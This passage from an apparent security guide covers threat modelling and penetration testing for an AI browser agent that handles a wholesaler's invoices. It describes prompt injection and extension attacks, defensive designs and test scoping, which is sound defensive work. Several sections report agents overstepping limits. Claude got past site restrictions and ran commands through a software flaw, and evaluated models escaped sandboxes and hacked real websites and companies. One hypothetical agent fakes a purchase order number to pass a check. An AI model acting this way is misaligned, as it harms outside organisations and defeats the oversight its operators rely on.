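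All of these attacks require the victim to have installed the attacker's extension. But the extension needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use, so a careful user reading the permission request would have had little reason to worry. The evidence is stronger for Chrome and Edge than for the other three products. Google and Microsoft fixed the flaws in their browsers, and both flaws have entries, known as CVEs, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The findings on the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account, although the firm said that all five vendors had paid it rewards.

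Another team, Manifold Security, had found a similar weakness in Claude for Chrome two months earlier. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that any other installed extension could make the agent read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. This happened silently if the user had set the agent to act without asking.

These findings give the wholesaler another reason to use a separate browser profile, since Chrome keeps a different set of extensions for each profile. The clerk's coupon finder would stay in the clerk's own profile. An administrator should still check that company policy doesn't install extensions in every profile.

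Agents also have ordinary software faults. Browser Use, one of the frameworks in the AgentBait study, lets developers restrict an agent to a list of allowed sites. According to CVE-2025-47241, versions before 0.1.45 could let an agent visit a site not on the list. A threat model that treated the list as a firm barrier would have been wrong until the developer updated Browser Use, however well the agent's language model behaved.

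Late updates are a related risk. Many agentic browsers are built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. When Chromium's developers fix a flaw, each company has to add the fix to its own product and ship it to users, and attackers can study the published fix in the meantime. A class of flaw can also stay open in one product months after it is fixed in another. In the BragJack case, Google fixed Chrome in early January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the related problem in Edge on 2 July. An assessor should record the product's browser engine version and find out how quickly the vendor has shipped past fixes.

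### The agent's own user

A user can misuse the agent, though threat models often treat the user only as a victim. An employee might ask it to collect customer records before leaving for a competitor, or to split a large purchase into several below the approval limit. Models refuse some requests of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, states that the model acts more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol when a user makes a harmful request, such as for help with fraud. This is of limited use to an employer, because splitting a purchase can be harmless in one company and a sacking offence in another, and the model may not know the company's rules.

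At the wholesaler, a dishonest clerk would gain little from the agent, because the clerk can already enter bills and send payments. But if the agent used the clerk's login, the clerk could create a false bill and blame the agent, because the accounting system's records might not show which of them had created it. A separate login for the agent largely removes that excuse.

Honest users are a more common problem. They make attackers' work easier when they paste in text they haven't read, approve actions out of habit or turn off confirmations that slow them down.

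### Mistakes, overreach and crossed limits

An agent can do damage even when no page is malicious and the user's request is reasonable. These failures can be split into three kinds that call for different safeguards. The agent may make a mistake, such as typing £1,540 as £15,400. It may be overeager and do more than the user asked, such as deleting an invoice email after entering the bill. Or it may take an action it has no authority to take, to get around a limit that keeps it from finishing the task.

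Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) documents cases of the third sort on real websites, found in the company's own testing and everyday use of Claude. In one group, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In others, it used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that a site had restricted, or got past the limits of one of its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States.

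Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world effect. It also considered them much less serious than the four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in response.

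A threat model should account for the fact that a capable agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around instead of a signal to stop. Suppose the accounting system won't save a bill without a purchase order number, and the invoice doesn't have one. A cautious agent would leave the bill for the clerk, but an overeager one might enter another order's number without any outsider's involvement. The record would then look complete, and the bill would pass a check meant to catch invoices for goods nobody ordered.

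Newer models appear to do this less. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office settings and found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and getting round controls. In a separate simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. These results are a reason to prefer the newer model, but they only compare it with an older model from the same company, and the clearest figure comes from coding. The wholesaler can find out how many wrong bills to expect only by running the agent on its own invoices.

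Some of the failures described earlier as attacks can also happen without an attacker. The Forbes advertisement was an ordinary advertisement, and in the SOPBench tests BrowserOS copied private data into a text box without any hostile instruction. An assessor who lists a threat under "advertisers" or "site operators" should ask whether the same harm could happen by accident, because the likelihood of an accident doesn't depend on anyone wanting to attack the organisation.

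### What attackers have done so far

Most of the published findings on browser agents are demonstrations by researchers. The Hacker News described BragJack as one, and PleaseFix also came from researchers. However, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that it had found instructions on live websites aimed at AI systems, including text meant to get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer. Such text proves that someone is attempting real attacks, but not that a browser agent obeyed it.

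The strongest evidence of harm to ordinary users concerns extensions. G DATA (2026), a German security company, examined Smart Sidebar, a Chrome extension with more than 400,000 users and an average rating of 4.6 stars. It is marketed as an AI assistant for browsing, reading and coding, but G DATA found that it collected information from the AI platforms its users visited. Spying on conversations with AI is simpler than taking over an agent, but the case shows that criminals can get a malicious extension into hundreds of thousands of browsers, which was the only condition BragJack needed.

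Few attacks on agents have been confirmed, but how reassuring that is remains a matter of judgement. Attackers may still find it easier to deceive people. Victims may also fail to notice attacks, since websites usually can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's and a company may attribute a strange payment to human error. Few organisations have run these agents for long. An assessor can fairly rate a sophisticated attack on a small wholesaler as unlikely this year, but should record that the evidence is thin and set a date to review the rating.

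### Checking the list against OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

Two public catalogues can help an assessor find threats that the team has missed. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The first risk on the list is that an attacker hijacks the agent's goal, and others include tool misuse, abuse of the agent's identity and privileges, and memory poisoning. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is a much larger catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It groups them by the attacker's aim at each stage, from studying the target to causing the final harm, and includes case studies.

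OWASP's list is short enough to go through in a meeting, and it covers matters that have little to do with hostile web pages. Its supply chain entry, for example, is relevant to the wholesaler because the agent is itself an extension, and a bad update from the vendor, or from someone who had broken into the vendor's systems, would arrive automatically. Its entry on misplaced trust in agents is a good reason to ask how carefully the clerk will check draft bills after six months without an error.

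ATLAS is more useful for working out how an attack would unfold. A threat model entry such as "false bill" describes only the outcome. The stages in ATLAS prompt the team to ask how the attacker would learn that an agent reads the mailbox, how hostile text would get in, and what the attacker would have to do before money moved. Each answer suggests a place to detect or prevent the attack and gives the penetration testers something to try.

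The OWASP list and ATLAS both have gaps. None of OWASP's ten headings is specific to browsers, so a team that started from the list could easily overlook embedded pages, other extensions or a button that moves. Gadgil and colleagues also point out that the list concentrates on attacks within one session and offers no method for testing whether an instruction persists into later ones. ATLAS is about adversaries, so it doesn't cover errors such as a mistyped amount. OWASP better accommodates harm without an attacker, mainly in its entries on tool misuse and rogue agents.

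Neither catalogue has an obvious place for a forged invoice that the agent copies perfectly. It is an old kind of fraud against the company that happens to pass through an AI system. This is the main reason for the organisation to write its own list from the map first, and then check it against the catalogues.

### Five threats to the invoice agent

The ranking below assumes the wholesaler has made the cuts to its first plan, so the agent can only read invoices and create draft bills. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured how often these attacks and failures happen to a company like this.

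| Rank | Threat | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent faithfully copies a forged invoice | High | High |
| 2 | An invoice contains planted instructions that change what the agent enters | Medium | High |
| 3 | The agent makes a mistake or oversteps its task | High | Low to medium |
| 4 | A malicious extension or an unpatched flaw gives an attacker control of the browser | Low | High |
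| 5 | The agent reuses a false detail from its memory | Low | Medium |

The forged invoice comes first because it takes no technical skill and anyone with the email address can try it. The agent can't change bank details, so a criminal would have to be an existing supplier or persuade a member of staff to add a new one. This makes the fraud harder, but the clerk used to read each invoice closely to copy it, and sometimes noticed something odd. When the agent does the copying, the clerk sees a neat draft bill, and the fraud may look more convincing than it did in the email.

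Unlike a simple forgery, planted instructions can affect other suppliers' invoices in the same session or add a false note that a manager has approved the bill. They rank second because the attacker has to know or guess that an agent is reading the mail, and has to get past the model's training. Both are likely to get easier as more companies use such agents and attackers learn what works.

Mistakes will almost certainly be the most frequent problem. Most will cost little, because an overpaid supplier is a known business that can return the money. The damaging ones defeat a check, like the borrowed purchase order number. A company with thousands of small invoices and few new suppliers could reasonably put mistakes first on its list of threats.

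An attacker who controlled the browser could read every invoice in the mailbox and use the agent's accounting login, although that login can only create drafts. The separate profile makes this unlikely as long as it has no other extensions and the browser is up to date. The memory threat is last because outside text rarely seems to get into memory by itself, and the company can remove the threat by switching memory off.

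Deceptive pages and badly timed clicks are not on the list because this agent visits only two sites, and the company trusts the operators of both. They would need to be added back if the wholesaler let the agent follow links to suppliers' billing sites. Under the company's first plan, stealing salaries from the HR portal or sending a payment would have been at or near the top of the list.

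## Choosing the safeguards to rely on

The ranking of the invoice agent's threats is valid only while the limits on its access stay in place. If an administrator later gave the agent the clerk's full accounting login, nobody reading the threat model would see that the ranking no longer applied. A threat model should therefore list the safeguards it relies on and the threats each one covers.

The wording of a safeguard in the threat model also affects how testers check it. If the safeguard is that the agent's login can't send payments, a tester can check it in an afternoon by signing in with that login and trying to send one. To test a claim that the agent ignores instructions planted in invoices, the tester has to try many invoices and report how often the agent obeyed. Testers may never check a safeguard that nobody wrote down. The residual risk is the risk that remains with the listed safeguards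 in place, so if the list is vague, the risk owner has nothing definite to accept or refuse.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Some safeguards restrict what an agent can do, while others only make it less likely to do harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same distinction. Controls on the agent's surroundings set a hard boundary, whereas training and classifiers affect only what the agent tends to do. Most organisations have five hard limits to choose from:

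- A separate browser profile keeps the agent out of every account that the organisation hasn't signed it in to.
- A dedicated account with few privileges restricts what the agent can do on a site it has to use. The site's own server enforces the restriction, so it doesn't depend on the browser.
- A site allowlist restricts which sites the agent can open. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a restrictive one for organisations that handle sensitive data.
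- A spending cap restricts how much the agent can lose. The bank, the card issuer or the shop has to enforce it. A line in the prompt telling the agent to spend no more than £50 is only a request to the model.
- A block on outbound traffic, set in the network or the operating system, stops data from leaving for any destination that the organisation hasn't approved.

These limits work the same way whether a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker causes the problem. Anthropic gives the example of credentials that never enter the agent's environment and so can't leak from it. Claude in Chrome can work this way with the password manager 1Password, which fills in the login itself and keeps passwords and one-time codes out of the model's context.

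Hard limits can fail through software faults, as Browser Use's list of allowed sites did. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products had been dependable, while a proxy it had written itself had failed. The wholesaler should therefore prefer a permission setting in its accounting system to a new filter written in-house. Anthropic also came to see each allowlist entry as permission for everything the agent can do at that address. If the wholesaler puts its invoice mailbox on the list, the agent can do anything the mailbox permits, so the ban on sending has to be set in the mailbox itself.

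Isolation can also make an agent harder to watch. Companies evaluating Claude Cowork found that their security monitoring couldn't detect activity inside the virtual machine where it ran. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Safeguards that work only some of the time

Model training, injection detectors, action classifiers and human confirmation make harm less likely but don't rule it out. Anthropic reports that attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests of Claude in Chrome, yet it strongly advises against using the product to manage financial accounts or to open work accounts with sensitive company data. The wholesaler's plan comes close to both of these uses, even with a login that can only create drafts.

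An organisation still needs these safeguards because a hard limit can remove only the authority that the job doesn't require. The invoice agent must be able to create bills, and a permission setting can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one. The threat model should record each safeguard as reducing a threat and note the product version, since the vendor can change a classifier without the customer noticing.

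Vendors usually combine several of them, and the published designs differ most in how much of the web page the checking model sees.

### Chrome's critic and its limits on origins

Parker described the design of Chrome's agent in December 2025. Each action goes through these steps:

1. The planning model reads the page and proposes an action. Google has trained it on known attacks, and marks page content so that the model gives more weight to the user's instructions.
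2. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't influence it directly.
3. If the critic rejects the action, the planner receives feedback and tries again. After repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.
4. Meanwhile, a classifier examines the page for planted instructions and can prevent actions based on them.

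The critic's isolation limits what it can check. It could probably confirm that typing an amount into a bill fits the task of entering invoices, but it may not have access to the amount on the invoice.

Chrome also limits the origins that an agent can use during a task, a safeguard Google calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent may only read from origins on one list, and may read, click and type on origins on another. It can't see content from any other origin, even when that content is embedded in a page it is allowed to read. Before the agent can open a new origin, a variant of the critic checks whether that origin is relevant to the task. If the model generates a web address itself, a fixed rule allows the agent to open it only if the address is known and public.

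The full design is stricter than what Google first released, which tracked only the second list, so an assessor should find out which version the organisation would run. The origin sets combine the two kinds of safeguard, because the browser enforces the lists regardless of the planner's output, but a model decides what goes on them. An allowlist written by an administrator doesn't depend on a model in this way, but someone has to maintain it.

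### Anthropic's checks on what goes in and what comes out

Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, checks both what the model reads and what it does. A probe first scans files, web pages and other tool results. If content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning telling the model to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request. A classifier then judges each action before it runs, in place of a human approver.

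Claude in Chrome has a similar pair. One classifier checks incoming content, and another checks every action and can block it or hold it for the user's approval. The second check is useful even when no page is hostile, because an agent can overreach on its own. Anthropic reports that auto mode in Claude Code catches about 83% of overeager actions.

The automatic check on actions in Claude in Chrome has access to the latest screenshot, but Chrome's critic doesn't. The screenshot gives the check more information, such as the amount on the screen, but also exposes it to the page's content. The vendors' descriptions don't establish which design works better, so an organisation choosing between the products would have to compare them on its own tasks.

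### A same-origin rule for agents

Trail of Bits proposes a rule that needs no model to judge anything. The harness keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat, and the length of the list determines what the agent may do:

- If the list is empty, the agent can send requests anywhere.
- If it has one origin, the agent can send requests only to that origin.
- If it has two or more, the agent can't send any, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

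Each file counts as a separate origin. Web search counts as several, so the agent could search only before it had read anything else. The rule would prevent leaks from one site to another, but the invoice agent could not work under it, because opening a single emailed PDF would put two origins on the list. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research, and gives no test results for it.

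Wang and colleagues built and tested a more permissive version, SOPGuard. It labels data with its origin when the agent reads it, and applies the same label to anything the agent writes using that data. If the agent is about to enter the data on a site with a different origin, SOPGuard stops and prompts the user. In the BrowserOS browser, it prevented every violation in the team's benchmark, increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%, and did not clearly affect how well the agent did its tasks.

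The invoice agent could work under SOPGuard, but the clerk would have to approve the transfer from the mailbox to the accounting system for every invoice. The approval requests would be the same for genuine and false invoices, so the clerk would soon approve them out of habit.

### SPIDES and labels inside the page

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, labels the parts of a page instead of the whole site. It uses information-flow control, a technique that attaches labels to data and checks them whenever the data moves. One label records whether the website's operator vouches for the content, and the other records who may see it. SPIDES then works as follows:

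1. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label their own pages. A shop would label a product's price as trusted, a customer's review as untrusted, and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. Everything on other sites counts as untrusted and public.
2. The harness replaces untrusted or private text with numbered placeholders before the agent's main model sees the page.
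3. If the task depends on hidden text, the agent can pass it to a second model that has no tools. The answer comes back as another placeholder. The agent can also ask to see the text, but this tightens the restrictions on the rest of the session. Once the agent has read a review, the whole session counts as untrusted.
4. The harness checks each action before carrying it out. A click or a submitted form on a trusted site can have consequences for the user's account, so nothing untrusted may have entered the session or the action. Filling in a box only sends data, so it can also go ahead if the receiving site is allowed to see that data. The harness asks the user about any action that fails its check, and it never lets the agent run its own code in a page.

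These rules don't depend on the model's good behaviour. The researchers tested them by assuming that an attacker controlled the output of any model that had read untrusted text, and no attack succeeded.

SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, depending on which of five models it used. Its effect on completion also varied by model. Completion, as calculated from the paper's breakdown, fell from about 88% to 77% with GPT-5.6 Terra but rose from about 58% to 67% with Claude Opus 5.5. Completion rose with Opus because the provider's safety filters had been refusing some tasks that involved passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of that text from the main model. SPIDES roughly doubled the estimated cost of running a task, to between $0.37 and $1.42.

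SPIDES depends on website operators to label their pages correctly and update the labels as the pages change. It also needs a user who can tell safe requests from unsafe ones, and the researchers assumed an ideal user. SPIDES prompted the user for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

Under these rules, the invoice agent could copy an invoice without its main model reading it. The second model would pick out the amount, and the agent would put the placeholder in the right box. The clerk would probably still have to approve each bill, because the invoice comes from a stranger and is private to the mailbox. The mailbox's operator could avoid these approvals by listing the accounting system as a permitted reader. Either way, the bill would contain whatever amount the sender had written.

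### Three alternatives to SPIDES

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. Unlike a click, a request has a definite meaning, such as "place this order". Each site publishes a list, called an agent sitemap, that matches its requests to named actions. The site or another trusted party writes policies for those actions, such as allowing an order only if the total is $50 or less. A model reads the user's task, but no web content, and selects the fewest policies that would allow the task. After the user confirms the selection, a browser extension blocks any request that those policies don't allow.

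Of the research designs, this one comes closest to a true spending cap, and it can also limit the number of orders. Three models selected the right policies for more than 94% of tasks in each category tested, and the extension made pages take 7.25% to 15% longer to load. The researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent could still finish. If a site's list omits an action, that action gets no added protection.

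*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't need websites to cooperate. For each button or link, the system gives a model only the user's task and the chain of page elements that contain it, and the model decides whether the task needs it. A second process works down the page's structure from the top and labels each layer before looking inside it, so a heading such as "Reviews" can mark what follows as written by strangers. Ordinary code then removes what the task doesn't need, makes other parts read-only and rejects any action the labels don't allow.

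The method works because text written by strangers rarely sits in the chain above a button. In a sample of more than 90,000 pieces of such text, only about 0.1% sat there without an earlier warning sign in the page. When the agent ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Prismata reduced the share of benchmark tasks completed from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. Prismata also covers only text, and its labels depend on a model's judgement.

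In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also hide strangers' text behind placeholders. If the agent needs to know something about the text, it asks a separate model, which can reply only with a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, so its reply can't contain an instruction. The site's owner is meant to label the untrusted regions. The researchers did this by hand with only 15 to 30 rules per site. They also had a model infer the labels from pages stripped of their text. It missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit but about one in ten on GitLab.

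| Design | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Cost in completed tasks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDES, by Zverev and colleagues | Untrusted data can't cause a consequential action or a leak without the user's approval | Correct labels from site operators and a discerning user | From 11 points lost to 9 gained, depending on the model | Some leaks between people who use the same site |
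| ceLLMate, by Meng and colleagues | The agent can't take a listed action that the policy forbids | A complete list of actions from each site, and a clearly worded task | Not measured | Misuse of permitted actions |
| Prismata, by Villa and colleagues | Strangers' text can't widen the agent's permissions, apart from the 0.1% of cases | An honest, well-secured site and accurate labels from a model | 3.3 points lost | Harm within the task's own permissions, and images |
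| Content masking, by Nikolić and colleagues | Planted instructions can't reach the agent | An honest site owner and correct labels | Little or none in its own tests | False values in the separate model's answers |

The designs were tested on different tasks and models, so their effects on performance and running cost can't be used to rank them. The results for content masking show how much the choice of tasks matters. It preserved the agent's performance on ten websites built by its developers, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the running cost. In the SPIDES tests, the agent's task completion rate with masking was 9 to 45 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's, depending on the model. Rivalry probably doesn't explain the difference, since Zverev was a joint first author of both papers.

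Third-party content is a problem for any design that relies on labels, because site owners can't label everything that scripts from advertisers and other companies add while a page loads. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) examined 1,270 real pages and found that the browser's standard records credited 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created each element and has the model consider one element at a time. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

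All of these are research systems, and the code for several is public. An organisation that runs its own harness could try them, but a customer of a commercial browser agent has to rely on the vendor's safeguards and the hard limits it sets itself.

### Confirmation prompts

Nearly all of these designs turn to the user when a rule can't settle the matter, so much depends on how well people answer.

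Products differ in when they ask the user for approval. Chrome's agent asks before it opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, and before it signs in with a saved password. Parker makes a weaker promise about purchases and messages, saying that the agent "will try to pause" before them. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, manual mode asks the user before each action. In automatic mode, the default in the Cowork side panel, Claude screens its own actions and asks only when something needs approval.

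Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of its permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but Anthropic also concluded that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows.

A later Anthropic study tested this more directly by mixing dangerous commands with ordinary ones. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reported that 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, and Anthropic was making the case for automatic approval at the time. The study also used commands for a coding agent rather than a browser agent. Still, the gap is so large that an organisation shouldn't rely on repeated approval prompts as its main defence.

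Hard limits can make approval prompts more useful by making them less frequent. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox where it could work freely, approval prompts fell by 84%. At SPIDES's average of 1.84 approvals per task, a clerk who handles forty invoices a day, each as a separate task, would face about 74 prompts.

People also need to understand what they are approving. Anthropic expected developers to be able to judge a technical command but didn't expect the same of office workers using Cowork, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary. The wholesaler's clerk may not know whether a click is safe but does know what a normal invoice from a regular supplier looks like, so the clerk should review the finished draft beside the original invoice before the weekly payment. Trail of Bits warns that asking users to review long documents can become "security theater", but most invoices are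 short enough to read.

### Safeguards for the invoice agent

The wholesaler can now match its safeguards to the five threats on its list.

| Threat | Hard limits | Partial safeguards | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | The login can't send payments or change bank details | The clerk's review | Any forgery that looks normal to the clerk |
| Planted instructions | The same login, a mailbox that can't send, and an allowlist of two sites | Model training, the vendor's classifiers and the clerk's review | A false draft that the clerk accepts |
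| Mistakes and overreach | The same login | The action classifier and the clerk's review | Small errors, and invented details that satisfy a check |
| Malicious extension or unpatched flaw | A separate profile with no other extensions, and the same login | Prompt updates | Exposure of the invoices, and false drafts |
| False detail from memory | Memory switched off | None needed | Any memory store that the company has missed |

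The threat model should state that the company relies on the draft-only login, the restricted mailbox, the separate profile and the allowlist, each of which has a setting that a tester can check. It should also list the vendor's classifiers, but the company shouldn't rely on them alone against a serious threat, because it can't inspect or repair them. A spending cap would add little, since the agent can't spend anything. The company could, however, require a manager's approval for any bill above a certain amount. Starting with a few suppliers would also limit early losses.

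These designs offer little protection against the forged invoice. It breaks none of their rules, because the sender is allowed to send invoices and the clerk asked the agent to read them and enter the bills. The login limits where the money can go, but only the clerk's review can keep a convincing forgery out of the weekly payment.

Better protection would require a record that the sender doesn't control. The company could refuse to pay for goods unless the bill matches both an order and a delivery note that its own staff created. This would not help with bills for electricity or emergency repairs, which often have neither, so the threat model should list forged invoices for these as a threat with no reliable safeguard.

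## Scoping the penetration test

A penetration test can check the safeguards in a threat model, but only within limits that the company and its testers agree on beforehand. The scope records what they will test and how, and the rules of engagement record what the testers may touch and when they must stop. A small company can fit both on one page.

### The model, the product or the company's own set-up

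A penetration test can target the language model alone, the vendor's product with its default settings, or the agent exactly as the company's staff will use it.

Testing the model alone is cheapest. Testers can compare models by sending each one thousands of invoices from a script, without opening a browser. But the results don't cover the harness, the logins or the browser. A model that is easily tricked may do little harm if its login can't make payments. Even a model that resists tricks is exposed if another extension can take over its browser.

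A test of the vendor's product can find flaws that affect every customer. This testing is mainly the vendor's job. Perplexity, for example, hired Trail of Bits to audit Comet before its launch. A customer who finds such a flaw can report it and work around it, but can't repair it.

The wholesaler should spend most of its budget on testing its own set-up, because that set-up will handle the invoices. Results can depend on the settings. Roesner and Kohlbrenner turned on the "Act without asking" setting in Claude for Chrome and gave Atlas's agent mode access to the user's logins. A company that uses different settings can't assume that their findings apply to it. The scope should therefore name the product version, the model, the settings and any other extensions in the browser. Vendors can update their products overnight, so the testers should check the versions each morning and repeat a few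 earlier attempts if anything has changed.

### What the attacker controls and knows

The threat model already defines what an attacker can control. In the invoice test, the attacker can send any number of emails and attachments to the invoice address, but has no access to the clerk's computer, the accounting system's servers or the vendor's systems. The testers don't need to write a malicious extension, since published research has shown what one can do. They only need to check that one can't be installed in the agent's browser profile.

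It is harder to decide how much the testers should know at the start. Testers who start with only an email address will behave more like a typical fraudster, but they may spend most of their paid time working out which product the company uses, a task for which a real attacker has no such deadline. It is usually better to give testers the product's name, the agent's standing instructions and a view of the accounting screens. They should also record which of these each successful attack needed, so that the risk owner knows if an attack works only for someone who has read the standing instructions.

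The scope must also specify whether testers may change an attack after seeing how the agent responds. Fixed attacks are easier to repeat after a repair, but they can badly understate the danger, as the SOPBench results with refined instructions showed. The wholesaler could give its testers three days to refine their attacks, then have them freeze the wording for the attempts that count. The testers would log the trial runs but exclude them from the results.

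### How many attempts, and with which safeguards

At three minutes each, 500 attack attempts take 25 hours to run, plus time to check the results. They could cover 500 scenarios once each or five scenarios 100 times each. Trying each scenario once would miss attacks that work only occasionally, while testing only five scenarios would leave most of the threat model untested. Fifty scenarios with ten attempts each is a reasonable compromise for a first test, although an attack that works one time in ten will still fail in all ten attempts about a third of the time.

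The main test should run with every safeguard on, because staff will use the agent that way. But testing only this setup can hide a weakness. If the company's site allowlist stops every attempt to send data out, the testers will not learn what would happen if the allowlist failed, as Browser Use's once did. A shorter second run with one safeguard relaxed can show how much the agent's security depends on that safeguard. The wholesaler could add one server run by the testers to the allowlist and see whether the agent sends it any data.

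The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has switched off vendors' filters against cyberattacks to find out the worst a model can do. An ordinary customer usually can't do this and has little reason to try.

### Copies, staging systems and live sites

Testers can run the agent on copied pages, a staging system or live sites. Copied pages on the company's own server are the safest and easiest to reset, but a copy of the accounting system won't enforce the real system's permissions. A staging system, a separate working version of the real one, does enforce them. Live sites are the most realistic, but anything that goes wrong on them affects real records and people.

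*AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns against testing on production systems without scope controls. An agent that obeys a planted instruction to send an email there will actually send it. AWS asks for a test environment similar enough to the real one to give valid findings, but separate enough that no attack can reach real resources. Tests that don't need a full connection to an outside service can use a mock version.

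The wholesaler's most important safeguard is the draft-only login, so the test needs a system that enforces it. A staging version of the accounting system, holding a fictional company's books, would be best. If the software's maker doesn't offer one, the wholesaler could open a second paid account and set up the same permissions. A new mailbox with the same restrictions can stand in for the real one. The testers should also look for connections out of the test environment, such as a staging system that emails suppliers whenever someone creates a bill.

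### What counts as success

An attack counts as successful when it causes an event that someone can check without relying on the agent's account, because an agent may claim to have ignored an instruction it obeyed, or to have saved a bill when it didn't.

For data theft, testers can seed the mailbox with an invented bank account number that appears nowhere else. If the number turns up in the log of the testers' server, the agent leaked it. The University of Washington team did much the same when it gave each test page a different fact about Alice. For false bills, testers can compare the accounting records with an answer sheet they wrote before the run.

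Testers should record successful attacks and also harmful actions that the agent attempted but a safeguard blocked. Ten blocked attempts and ten refusals both give a score of zero, but in the first case the company depends entirely on the safeguard. Testers should also record partial successes, such as revealing half an account number, and whether the agent completed its ordinary task. If they don't record task completion, an agent that entered no bills at all would get a perfect security score.

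### Whose permission the test needs

The wholesaler can authorise a test of its own computers and accounts, but the agent also uses systems owned by others, including the mail provider, the maker of the accounting software and the vendor of the agent. Each owner has to authorise in writing anything beyond normal use of its systems. For example, the wholesaler's login to a supplier's billing site lets it download invoices, but doesn't allow anyone to plant hostile text there or test what a misled agent would do with the site's forms.

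Roesner and Kohlbrenner avoided most of this problem through their choice of sites and accounts. They attacked only test sites they had built, although they looked at a few harmless public sites, such as news sites, while exploring. The lead researcher owned every account, and the team paid for the services where necessary. Their attacks retrieved nothing they couldn't already see in their own browser. They also worked by hand, so they put no more load on vendors' servers than an ordinary user would.

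The agent's vendor is also a third party, because every attempt runs on its servers. Terms differ between products and change often, so the company has to read the current ones. They commonly forbid customers from bypassing a product's safeguards, and a vendor might treat a planted instruction as an attempt to do so, even if the customer planted it in its own mailbox. A vendor's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, may permit some tests within stated limits. If the terms are unclear, the company should ask the vendor and keep the answer. It should also test from a separate account, because the vendor may mistake the test for an attack and suspend the account used.

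The law is unsettled where an agent chooses its own actions. Hanstock, a British barrister who specialises in cybersecurity, explains that an offence under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 depends on whether the person causing a computer to do something has authority. Parliament wrote the section with human decisions in mind. If a customer authorises a testing firm and the firm's AI agent decides which systems to probe, no reported UK case has addressed whether the authority covers the agent's choices. Some contracts now state that it does, but no court has tested the wording. A contract also can't bind the owner of an outside system that the agent accesses.

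Hanstock writes about agents that carry out tests, but the same difficulty applies to the wholesaler's invoice agent, which is the one being tested. If misled, it could also open a site that nobody had chosen. In December 2025 the UK government committed to a statutory defence for cybersecurity research, which may eventually clarify the position. Until then, the practical answer is to make sure the agent can't reach anyone else's systems during the test.

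### Tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, three AI companies and AISI disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real outside systems. Most of these cases occurred during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. According to Digital Trends, they got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other organisations. In a second case, an outside laboratory mistakenly gave an OpenAI model live internet access, and the model hacked a real website.

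OpenAI's first disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. When the model couldn't reach the fictional company, it attacked the real website and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at the time had not noticed anything.

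Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Irregular was also running the test in which Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. That test was apparently misconfigured too, although Gemini reportedly took no information.

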